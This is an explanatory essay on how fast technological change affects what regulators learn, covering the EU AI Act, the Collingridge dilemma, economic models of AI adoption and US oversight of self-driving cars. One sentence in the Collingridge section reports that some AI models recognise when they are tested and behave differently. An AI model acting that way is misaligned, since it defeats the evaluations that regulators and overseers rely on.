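# How the Speed of Technological Progress Affects What Regulators Learn

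## What is regulatory learning, and why would speed matter to it?

Regulatory learning is the process by which a regulator gathers evidence about a technology, interprets it, changes its rules or enforcement, and checks the result. Scholars have studied it in fields including banking supervision, air pollution and artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, many of them have worried that a technology that improves or spreads quickly may turn into something else before regulators finish a rule for it.

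The European Union's AI Act, which puts safety duties on AI systems according to the risk they pose, is a recent case. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act before all of it had come into force (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, The Regulatory Review). Even a provision meant for learning was delayed. The Act required every member state to open a regulatory sandbox by August 2026. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms operate under relaxed or tailored rules while the regulator observes. An amending law moved the deadline to August 2027 (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, *MARLA*, 2026).

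Speed explains only part of this. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser add that political commentators attributed the revision to pressure from the Trump administration. A government can rewrite a rule because it has learned something or because a trading partner objects, and the amended text may look the same either way.

### Four steps, and what speed does to each

Buscemi and colleagues divide regulatory learning under the AI Act into five stages, from translating a legal requirement into a test to adapting the law itself. In a simpler loop that fits any technology, evidence arrives, someone interprets it, rules or enforcement change, and someone checks whether the change worked. That check produces new evidence, and the loop starts again.

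Under the AI Act, much of regulators' evidence comes from the firms and auditors who try to comply. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that one firm's experience is too weak a signal to influence lawmakers, so national authorities, standards bodies and advisory boards have to combine many such signals and pass them upward. This takes time, and if firms replace their products every few months, the reports an authority collects describe several different products. A hundred such reports may provide much less evidence about the product now on sale than a hundred reports on that product would.

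Interpretation is slow for a different reason, which is that engineers and lawyers understand the same requirement differently. Buscemi and colleagues observe that an engineer asked to assess a system's "robustness" will look for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer reading the same article of the Act will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's answer. For many of the properties that the Act requires, experts have not agreed on what score counts as compliance. They could work this out over years if the technology were stable, but when it changes quickly they have to start again before they have finished. Regulators can also focus on the wrong danger. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that the authorities of the early railway age feared passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger from boilers,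 which did explode.

The third step depends on the rule cycle, the time from recognising a problem to having an enforceable rule, and then to revising it. If the cycle takes four years and a new generation of the product appears every year, each rule addresses a product four generations old. Legislators sometimes add to this lag, regardless of how fast technology changes. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011) gives the example of the US ozone statute. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to an ozone standard and did not provide for changes to it, although the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

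Checking the result is probably the easiest step to skip. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write that regulatory consensus is hard to win and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. Speed also makes checking technically harder. A regulator who compares injuries before and after a new rule needs other conditions to stay the same. If the product has improved in the meantime, or the number of users has tripled, the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the effects of those changes.

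### What "pace" can mean

People who say a technology is moving fast may mean several things. One is capability progress, which is improvement in what the technology can do, whether or not many people use it. Another is deployment speed, which is how quickly people put it to use at scale. A third is how abruptly either one begins.

Widespread use of a technology can lag its capabilities by years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, distinguishes among the technology itself, access to it, adoption (people and firms building it into their work), and diffusion across sectors and countries. Cost, uncertain returns and resistance slow the move from one stage to the next. Each delay gives regulators time to study a capability before most people encounter it.

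The delays seem to be shrinking, at least for software. The panel notes that electricity took decades to reach most households and that the web needed about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT had 100 million in two months. That comparison exaggerates ChatGPT's relative speed, because 100 million is only a tenth of a billion. But the panel also puts weekly users of conversational AI at more than a billion by mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, which is a fairer comparison with the web's 15 years.

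Rapid capability progress, rapid deployment and an abrupt start cause different problems for regulators. Rapid capability progress makes evidence outdated, because studies describe versions that have since been improved. Rapid deployment exposes more people to harm before anyone understands it, and creates customers, employees and investors who will resist a later rule. An abrupt start puts the technology into use before regulators can hire engineers and ask for legal powers. This can hinder them even if growth afterwards is slow.

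### Doing, waiting and undoing

Whether fast deployment hurts learning depends on how the harm can be detected. Some harms show up only through use. If a fault injures one user in a million, a trial with ten thousand people will almost certainly miss it, while a population of ten million will have about ten injuries. In such cases regulators learn by doing, so more deployment gives them more evidence, and a cautious rollout can leave them ignorant for longer.

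Other harms take time to appear, however many people are exposed. Suppose that a product causes an illness after three years of use, and that nobody gives it up. If the number of users doubles every three years, then after three years half of them have used it long enough to fall ill. If the number doubles every year, only one in eight has. The other seven have already been exposed, but the illness doesn't yet show in their medical records. This is learning by waiting, in which the evidence comes from research and the passage of time. Faster deployment adds exposure much sooner than it adds knowledge. Most technologies involve both kinds of learning, and economists have built formal models of the trade-off.

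Neither kind of learning works well for rare disasters. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses nuclear power and civil aviation as examples. Most people, and even most institutions that run such systems, will never see a severe failure, so they can learn about one from experience only indirectly, through smaller faults. Both industries nevertheless built up good safety records, which the article attributes partly to several layers of redundant protection and to a limited number of competent operators working with standard designs.

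Irreversibility is how hard it is to withdraw a deployed technology once harm is found. The more irreversible a technology is, the more damage results from learning about the harm late. American regulation of car exhaust began after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but it did catch up. The UCLA article counts this pattern as a success only where the delay has caused no collapse or permanent loss in nature. A technology can also become hard to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with physics. Once a developer publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produced), anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot revoke access. It may also be impossible in practice to recall a product that other industries depend on, even if a recall is possible in principle.

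### The pacing problem and the case for waiting

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The business writer Larry Downes put it in an often-repeated line from *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, quotes the line in a 2018 essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front and remarks that Downes saw the gap as closer to a benefit than a problem.

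Marchant and colleagues did mean it as a complaint. In the introduction to their book, Andrew Askland argues that law works by applying principles to facts, so a legislature or court that misunderstands the facts will pick the wrong principle or apply the right one badly. Askland's example is privacy, where legislators write rules against particular data practices, the practices change, and the wording doesn't cover the new ones. In a later chapter, Marchant offers evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts all react more slowly than they did some decades ago.

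Writing laws in general terms helps less than one might hope. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that the US Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral language, but home video recorders still led to disputes that lawmakers had not foreseen. It describes the resulting choice as one between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing.

One criticism of the idea is that it treats technology as an outside force that acts on society. Another essay on the Technology Liberation Front replies that firms make products for customers, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people take up anything new. If Hanson is right, deployment cannot run very far ahead of adaptation. This is a fair point about markets, but it applies poorly to regulators. A teenager can adapt to a new app in an afternoon,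 but an agency may need much longer to find out how the app affects teenagers.

The more serious objection is that the gap between technology and regulation may be sensible. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* describes a "planned and constructive lag", in which regulators hold back until a technology matures because they expect to write the rule only once. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, explains the case for waiting using real options, a concept from finance. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. It has value when the investment is hard to reverse, its payoff is uncertain and the investor can choose when to make it. Regulation often meets these conditions, so passing a rule today, besides its direct costs, gives up the chance to write a better one next year.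 Rinehart also argues that waiting doesn't leave AI without oversight, because the US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer-protection law, product recalls and the courts.

Askland's introduction gave an answer fourteen years earlier. Technologies become locked in when other systems come to depend on them, and it may then be too late to switch to a better design, even if everyone can see that it is better. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for clarity to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

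Both sides base their arguments on irreversibility, but they disagree about whether the rule or the technology would be harder to undo. Rinehart's argument for waiting is strong when the rule would be harder to undo, and weak in the opposite case. It also depends on someone gathering information during the wait, because the option to regulate later gains value from new information. A regulator who neither monitors the technology nor requires reports from its makers may know little more after five years than at the start.

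### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

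Thierer calls Collingridge's dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two claims are different, though closely related. The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law, so it would disappear if legislators worked faster. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology becomes entrenched before regulators understand its effects, which could happen even if legislators acted quickly. Speed matters to the dilemma in a narrower way, by shortening the period in which regulators know something and can still act on it.

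Thierer also says that many scholars who invoke the dilemma want to resolve it through precaution, restricting new technologies until their makers prove them safe. Collingridge's own remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, were to keep looking for errors, prefer decisions that are easy to correct, keep several technical options alive, and favour systems of many small units over a few huge ones. All of these are based on the assumption that regulators will get things wrong at first, and are meant to make those mistakes less damaging.

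Collingridge based his dilemma mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. The UCLA article tests it against four more decades of experience and finds that the extreme version, in which control always comes too late, is plainly false. Most of the successes involved new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. A novel engine still emits gases whose effects chemists and doctors already understand, so regulators need not wait to see what harm it does. Advocates of control often lost the first attempt or two and won later, as the harm grew and the remedies got cheaper. The dilemma was much harder to manage where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a broad and poorly defined capability. AI fits the last description well, and arguably all of them.

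In July 2026 the UN panel restated Collingridge's point for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The panel blames the pace of AI development for the delay, which links the dilemma to the pacing problem. It also notes that some AI models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which a steam boiler could not do, so even timely evidence can mislead. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends, among other things, tracking how systems behave after release.

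### Telling learning from activity

Trials, reports and amendments are easy to count, but they don't prove that a regulator learned anything. Buscemi and colleagues cite a 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence that the benefits to participating firms led to better regulation overall. They conclude that regulators learn from experiments only if someone sets the objectives beforehand, keeps the negative results, reports in a form that allows comparison, and has a way to get the findings to the people who write the rules. Five questions follow from the loop, and they apply to any regulator and any technology.

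1. Did anyone collect evidence about the technology's effects in use, including evidence that its makers or the regulator would have preferred not to see?
2. Was the evidence right? The railway authorities had a hypothesis about speed, and it was wrong.
3. Did rules or enforcement change because of the evidence, or for some other reason?
4. How long did the change take, measured against how far the technology had moved by then?
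5. When a rule turned out to be mistaken, did anyone correct it?

A regulator can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, for example by acting quickly on poor evidence, which satisfies the fourth but not the second. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also warn against fixing the detailed meaning of a rule too early. They argue that some legal uncertainty makes engineers, auditors and officials work out together what a requirement should mean in practice. A regulator who settles every detail at the outset may get a fast answer to the fourth question and never reach the fifth.

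## Do economic models say that slower deployment teaches regulators more?

Economists have built several models of how to regulate a technology that promises large benefits but may turn out to be harmful. Most are about AI, though little of the mathematics is specific to it. In the four models most relevant to regulatory learning, slower deployment never gives a regulator more evidence by a given date, but it can give the regulator more evidence by the time the technology reaches a given number of users. Fewer people are then exposed to any harm when the regulator discovers it. The models reach opposite conclusions about whether this is worth delaying the benefits, because they start from different assumptions, all of which look fairly reasonable.

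### Evidence that arrives with time

The best-known argument for going slowly comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a "disaster" reveals this at a random date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology suffers damage each year. Some sectors can switch back, but others are stuck, as schools might be if chatbots turned out to harm learning. The disaster could be a wave of disinformation or mass unemployment rather than a single event.

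In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring. Suppose that the initial chance of danger is 20%, and that a dangerous technology takes ten years on average to cause a disaster. After ten years without one, Bayes's rule puts the chance of danger at about 8%, whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on adoption. They do so mainly for simplicity, and defend the assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. Under this assumption, slower adoption teaches society nothing extra and only limits the number of sectors stuck with the technology if it proves dangerous.

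For each sector, there is a best time to adopt. It comes when the sector's potential damage falls below a threshold $L$, which solves

$$\frac{L-\alpha}{\rho-g_N}=\frac{\alpha-e^{-q}}{\mu\lambda\eta}-\frac{e^{-q}}{\rho-g_O}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the output a sector gets from each unit of the new technology's quality, $L$ is damage in the same units, and $e^{-q}$ is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's. $\mu$ is the current chance that the new technology is dangerous, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology's danger becomes apparent, and $\eta$ is the chance that a sector is stuck. The discount rate $\rho$ measures how much less society values output a year later, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies.

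With $\alpha=1$, $\rho=0.05$, $g_O=0.02$, $\mu=0.2$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\eta=0.5$ and a new technology 1.5 times as good as the old one, the right-hand side is 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the threshold is 1 + 0.02 × 11.1, or about 1.22. If it improves by 4.5% a year, the threshold falls to 1 + 0.005 × 11.1, or about 1.06. If damages are spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 2, the best level of adoption is 22% of sectors for the slower-improving technology and 6% for the faster one, even though the two are equally good today and equally likely to be dangerous.

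This happens because damage grows along with the technology. A yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at $g_N$ has a present value of $1/(\rho-g_N)$, which is 50 at 3% growth and 200 at 4.5%, so the damage from being stuck is four times as large. Faster growth also makes the technology's benefits larger, but most of these lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices few of them. The result also depends on the chance of being stuck. If that chance rises from 50% to 60%, adoption of the slower-growing technology halves, from 22% to 11%.

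The comparison above holds the new technology's lead fixed at 1.5. In practice, a faster-growing technology also pulls ahead sooner, which is a reason to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this effect can justify adopting the faster-growing technology more widely only in the early years. In the example, after ten years without a disaster, the slower-growing technology should be in every sector and the faster-growing one in just under half. Their own illustration uses wider damages and a disaster that takes 20 years on average to appear. There, full adoption takes about 40 years for a technology that grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 for one that grows by 3.8%.

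The case for slower deployment depends on damage being large and growing with capability. If damage is smaller than the output the technology brings, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same holds if damage is a fixed amount, as Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024). They argue that growing damage describes AI better, since a better language model can write better disinformation. This is plausible for deliberate misuse but less so for accidents, because a more capable system may well make fewer mistakes.

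In the same model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax on using the technology can correct this. The right tax falls as society grows more confident that the technology is safe and rises as the potential damage grows. In the long run it falls to zero only if $\lambda$ is greater than $g_N$, that is, only if reassurance arrives faster than the technology improves. That condition holds in the example. But if a technology's danger took 50 years on average to become apparent, $\lambda$ would be 0.02, and the tax would eventually rise without limit at either growth rate. This result is probably the closest any of the four models comes to formalizing the pacing problem.

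### Evidence that comes only from use

The economist Joshua Gans changes one assumption and gets nearly the opposite advice. His model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that nobody learns about harm unless people use the technology. The model has two periods. In the first, society chooses what share of possible uses to allow. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals that share, so a 30% rollout has a 30% chance of exposing the harm. Society then chooses the share again.

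Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of $b=1$ and, if the technology is harmful, a harm of $d=4$. A gain in the second period is worth $\delta=0.9$ of the same gain now. If society has no prospect of learning more, it should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm, $\mu$, is below 25%.

Now suppose the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4), but it reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful technology, the second period brings 1 with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.63 today. Full adoption is therefore right, with an average net gain of 0.43, even though it does more harm than good on average in the first period.

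If society cannot withdraw a harmful technology, the technology continues to cause a net loss of 3 in the second period. This reduces the value of full adoption by 0.9 × 0.3 × 3, or 0.81, to −0.38. Even the best partial rollout loses about 0.07, so the right choice is not to adopt at all.

At a 20% chance of harm, the technology is worth having on average. Society should adopt it fully if it can withdraw it later. If it cannot, the best share for the first period is

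$$x=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{b-\mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)}$$

which comes to about 69%. The formula has a simple origin. Information about harm is useful only if society discovers the harm and still has uses that it has not yet committed. The chance of discovery is $x$ and the uncommitted share is $1-x$, so the value of learning is proportional to $x(1-x)$, which is highest at one half. The expected benefit of the technology then pushes the best share above one half, and an expected loss pushes it below.

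| Chance of harm | If nobody can learn | If use gives evidence and society can withdraw | If use gives evidence and society cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full |
| 20% | full | full | 69% |
| 28% | none | full | 42% |
| 30% | none | full | none |
| 40% | none | none | none |

In the 28% row, society expects the technology to do more harm than good and cannot undo its adoption, but it should still allow 42% of uses in order to learn about the technology's effects. At 30%, this is no longer worthwhile.

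The printed solutions in the January 2024 draft contain algebra errors. Applied to this example, they give a cut-off of 61% for full, reversible adoption, but the draft's payoffs imply 39%. The figures in the table are based on the payoffs. The errors don't affect the paper's main conclusion that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Gans (2025), the version published in the journal *Economic Policy*, repeats this conclusion.

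The link between use and discovery is a weaker point, because few real harms appear only at full deployment. Suppose a product injures one user in a thousand in a country with ten million potential users. A 1% rollout reaches 100,000 people and produces about 100 injuries, enough for a regulator to notice. Beyond that point, faster deployment adds injuries but hardly any evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds on the possibility of learning from limited use. Its regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm at once or send it to a supervised trial, then uses the trial's results to release or withdraw it.

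Gans accepts that pre-release testing works well for medicines and building materials, because they behave much the same in the laboratory as outside it. Testing is less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial might show that generative AI makes it harder to assess pupils and reduces their motivation, but not what happens once schools and pupils have changed how they teach and learn. So Gans's assumption fits harms that appear only when a large part of society has adopted the technology. These harms are often also the hardest to reverse, and the model's support for speed is weakest when harms are hard to reverse.

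### Both kinds of evidence, and a limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Some side effects, such as an illness that takes years to develop and affects few people, may appear only after both wide use and a long wait.

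The firm may learn things privately, so it knows at least as much as the regulator. It also gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. The regulator can tax the firm or cap its activity, but doesn't know what the firm knows, how it learns, or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale in each period. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap at no charge, but may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap rises when the evidence is reassuring and stays the same when the evidence is bad.

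Gans's example with a 20% chance of harm and irreversible adoption can illustrate this with one added assumption. If waiting one period would reveal a harmful technology half the time, regardless of how much it was used, the best first-period adoption share would fall from 69% to 37%, because society could learn a good deal without committing itself to the technology. The speed limit would therefore be 37% in the first period. In the second, it would rise to 100% if no sign of harm had appeared and stay at 37% otherwise.

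Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no scheme of taxes and caps has a better worst-case outcome than this cap, where the worst case covers anything the firm might learn and any preferences within the range they allow. The firm might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and then no scheme can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so no scheme can guarantee more than that. The cap always does at least that well. If the firm goes right up to the cap, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stays below, it must have a reason, and because the firm is less worried about harm than society is, any reason strong enough to stop it is strong enough for society too.

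In the example, a firm that bore only a third of society's net loss from a harmful technology would deploy fully at once if nobody stopped it. Leaving aside what it might learn later, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of harm was above 50%. Society's break-even point is 25%, so the regulator should welcome any hesitation by this firm.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A rule that looks good in advance can become unattractive once the technology has grown or the regulator has ruled out some possibilities. A firm that foresees this may slow down or speed up to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with the best guarantee across both learning and preferences that the regulator would never want to replace. Other policies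 can match its guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later have reason to abandon them.

The comparison with a tax is useful because economists usually favor taxes on harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies a firm that learns privately as it does research. Under a simple tax on research, the worst case is a firm that stays just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, whereas a hard quota would stop it.

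These results are about worst cases, and a regulator who cared about average outcomes might choose differently. They also assume that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society. A firm that captures little of a technology's benefit but would bear most of the blame for a failure may be too cautious, and a cap on speed would not correct that. Most importantly, the cap depends on the regulator's own information, so it will be set at the wrong level if the regulator has badly misjudged the chance of harm.

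### Evidence that firms keep to themselves

Firms often know more than the regulator, so it could learn by asking them. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study when this works. In their model, an incumbent dominates the existing market, and both the incumbent and several entrants have developed products that use an innovation. If the regulator approves the innovation, the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The firms know the quality of every product, while the regulator knows only how likely each level of quality is. The firms can lobby the regulator but cannot prove their claims.

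The entrants currently earn nothing, so each recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, however bad its product is. The regulator therefore can't learn from their advice whether the innovation is good for society. The incumbent's advice is more credible because the incumbent would lose by replacing a good product with a worse one. But it recommends approval only if it would win the new market itself, so it does not disclose the innovation's benefits when an entrant has the best product.

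Competition makes this worse. Suppose the regulator refuses innovations by default, and each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one. With only the incumbent, the regulator approves the innovation half the time, and always correctly. With two firms it approves 37.5% of the time, with five firms 19%, and with ten firms 10%. The regulator hears about fewer better products, even though the chance that at least one firm has one rises from 50% to over 99%.

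When there are so many firms that the regulator expects a good product and approves by default, the regulator makes the opposite mistake. An entrant's support stops the incumbent from persuading the regulator to reject the product, so the regulator approves some harmful innovations.

Callander and Li use FM radio as their historical example. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant radio company, told the US Federal Communications Commission that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and with the new technology of television. The commission restricted FM, and listeners waited more than a decade for a better service. Callander and Li can explain this without bribery or a cosy relationship, because RCA was the only firm whose advice the commission had reason to trust.

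One possible remedy is to promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the innovation, so that it gains by speaking up. If firms value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, a ten-year monopoly would persuade the incumbent to recommend an innovation that will eventually destroy its position, as long as the innovation raises its profit by more than about 54% during those ten years. The drawback is that the incumbent would face no competition in that time.

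The result depends on how firms behave when they have nothing at stake. In another equilibrium, every firm tells the truth, and with three or more firms the regulator can spot a single liar. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it requires firms that cannot win to lobby anyway, for the benefit of their rivals. Setting it aside seems right for ordinary lobbying, but an agency that can demand documents and test results need not rely on what firms volunteer. Callander and Li say their model doesn't cover innovations where firms can supply hard evidence, such as medicines that go through clinical trials.

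The basic version of the model does not include time, so it cannot directly show whether slower deployment teaches regulators more. Indirectly, it suggests that if a fast-moving field attracts many entrants, its regulator may have more firms to talk to and less reason to believe them.

### What the answer depends on

The harms from one product can differ in where the evidence comes from, whether deployment is reversible and who has the information. A chatbot's factual errors show up in use, and the developer can correct many of them with an update, so Gans's case for fast deployment applies. The chatbot's effects on how children learn may take years to appear, and schools may find it hard to go back, which is much closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay. The developer may be the first to know how much the chatbot helps a hacker, so the regulator needs access to the developer's tests,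 and slower deployment would be a poor substitute. A single speed for the whole product will probably be wrong for at least one of these harms.

Waiting also helps only if it produces evidence or makes AI safer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning happens at a fixed rate as time passes. In a more recent model, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), time makes AI safer only through safety research, and the regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how productive that research is. In one scenario, Gan caps monthly risk and limits delay to one year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

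A more basic omission is that the four main models treat a technology as either harmful or safe from the outset, so improvement cannot make a safe technology harmful. Evidence in these models therefore never goes out of date, although outdated evidence is one of the main ways in which rapid capability progress obstructs learning. A small change to the Acemoglu and Lensman example shows the effect. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that new capabilities make a safe version dangerous. The estimated chance of danger starts at 20% and is still 20% after ten quiet years, or after 50, because the reassurance from each quiet year exactly offsets the new risk. This removes most of the case for adopting the technology as confidence grows.

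### A regulator that is itself slow

The largest gap in these models is that the regulator withdraws the technology or freezes the cap as soon as bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that they deliberately leave out the time that laws and institutions need to respond. They show that their result still holds if waiting also gives society time to reduce the harm, but even then the regulator adjusts the cap without delay.

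In Gans's example with a 30% chance of harm, full adoption was right if society could withdraw the technology, and no adoption was right if it could not. Now suppose the product can still be switched off just as easily, but a ban takes time to come into force after the harm is discovered. If each period lasts five years, full adoption remains the best choice as long as the regulator can complete the ban within about one year and eleven months. With a longer delay, a partial rollout is best. If the ban takes more than about three years and two months, society should not adopt the technology at all.

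When regulators are slow to act, a reversible technology behaves like an irreversible one, which weakens the case for learning quickly from use. Delay causes another problem when the technology is also improving because, as *Law Proofing the Future* puts it, rulemaking "assumes a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives".

Slowness can also leave the regulator without the power to act. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, starts from Gans's assumption that regulators learn only as an industry grows, and adds that a growing industry gains money, employees and political allies. By the time the regulator knows which rule is right, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle. In this account, reversibility declines as the industry expands, so the deployment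 that produces the evidence also reduces the regulator's chance of using it. Callander therefore suggests deciding which agency will be in charge before anyone knows what the rules should be.

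## What did regulators learn from self-driving cars, which spread slowly?

Self-driving cars are a good test of the economic models because they improved for two decades while very few people used them. American regulators had a long wait with little exposure, which is what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend for a risky technology. The regulators learned a lot about crashes and acted on two serious faults while fleets were still small. Yet as of December 2026, the United States has no national standard for how well a driverless car must drive.

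### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert on its own. The best entrant traveled less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and in 2007 six completed a race through mock city streets with other traffic. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 that later became Waymo.

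By 2016 much of the industry thought the work was nearly done. Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing fleet by 2021. John Zimmer, a founder of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. All three were wrong. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, but its fleet is still small. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that a federal inquiry in November 2026 covered 2,895 Waymo cars, nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet. That implies a fleet of about 4,000, in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles.

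Regulation probably delayed self-driving cars less than the enormous number of unusual situations they encounter on real streets. Arizona required very little of companies, and Phoenix still had to wait until 2020.

### How California staged the risk

California took a more cautious approach than Arizona. Since 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits to test self-driving cars with a trained person at the wheel. In 2018 it added a permit for testing with nobody at the wheel and another for deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them.

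Each permit exposes more people to the cars than the last. At first a human can take over, then nobody can, then members of the public ride along, and finally the service runs commercially. Each stage also gives regulators data for the next decision. Testers had to report collisions within ten days and report each year their mileage and "disengagements", the times when the human took over or the system gave up control.

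This is fairly close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but the data had weaknesses. Companies used their own judgment about which disengagements to count, and a company that practised on difficult streets looked worse than one that stayed on easy ones. The yearly report covered only testing, so the state lost this data just as a company began to carry the public in earnest.

### What the federal crash order collects

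The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls. Until 2021 it heard about crashes of automated cars mainly from the press, the police or companies that volunteered the information. Manufacturers also filed reports, but only quarterly. These reports did not identify automated vehicles and could leave out a death unless someone had alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

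In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that made crash reports compulsory. The agency used an existing power to demand information from companies, so it avoided the long process of writing a regulation.

The order applies only to the 106 manufacturers, developers and operators it currently names. They must report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises.

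In 2021 companies had one day to report any serious crash, including one that counted as serious only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. The 2023 version gave them five days for those two cases. An amendment in force since 16 June 2025 loosened the reporting requirements much further.

| Crash or duty | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | One day, update within ten | Five days |
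| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day if involved, update within ten | Five days, if struck |
| Air bag or tow-away only | Five days | Five days, but tow-aways count only for automated driving systems |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All of them, monthly | Monthly, subject to tests such as likely damage above $1,000 |
| Nothing new to report | Monthly confirmation | No report |
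| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |

Companies complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call at weekends and holidays. NHTSA agreed, partly because it often did not follow up for several days. It also found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. Regulators would learn little from shortening the deadline again unless NHTSA had people ready to read the reports.

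Between mid-June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, the agency's contact with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These results came from an order that NHTSA has revised three times.

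The totals are much less useful for judging how safe the cars are. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Fifty crashes in ten million miles is a better record than ten crashes in half a million, but the reports would show only the number of crashes. Counts from before and after June 2025 are also not comparable, because the definition of a reportable crash changed. Even NHTSA struggles to predict the counts. In 2026 it estimated that companies would have to report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year, while the 2025 figures suggest fewer than 1,000.

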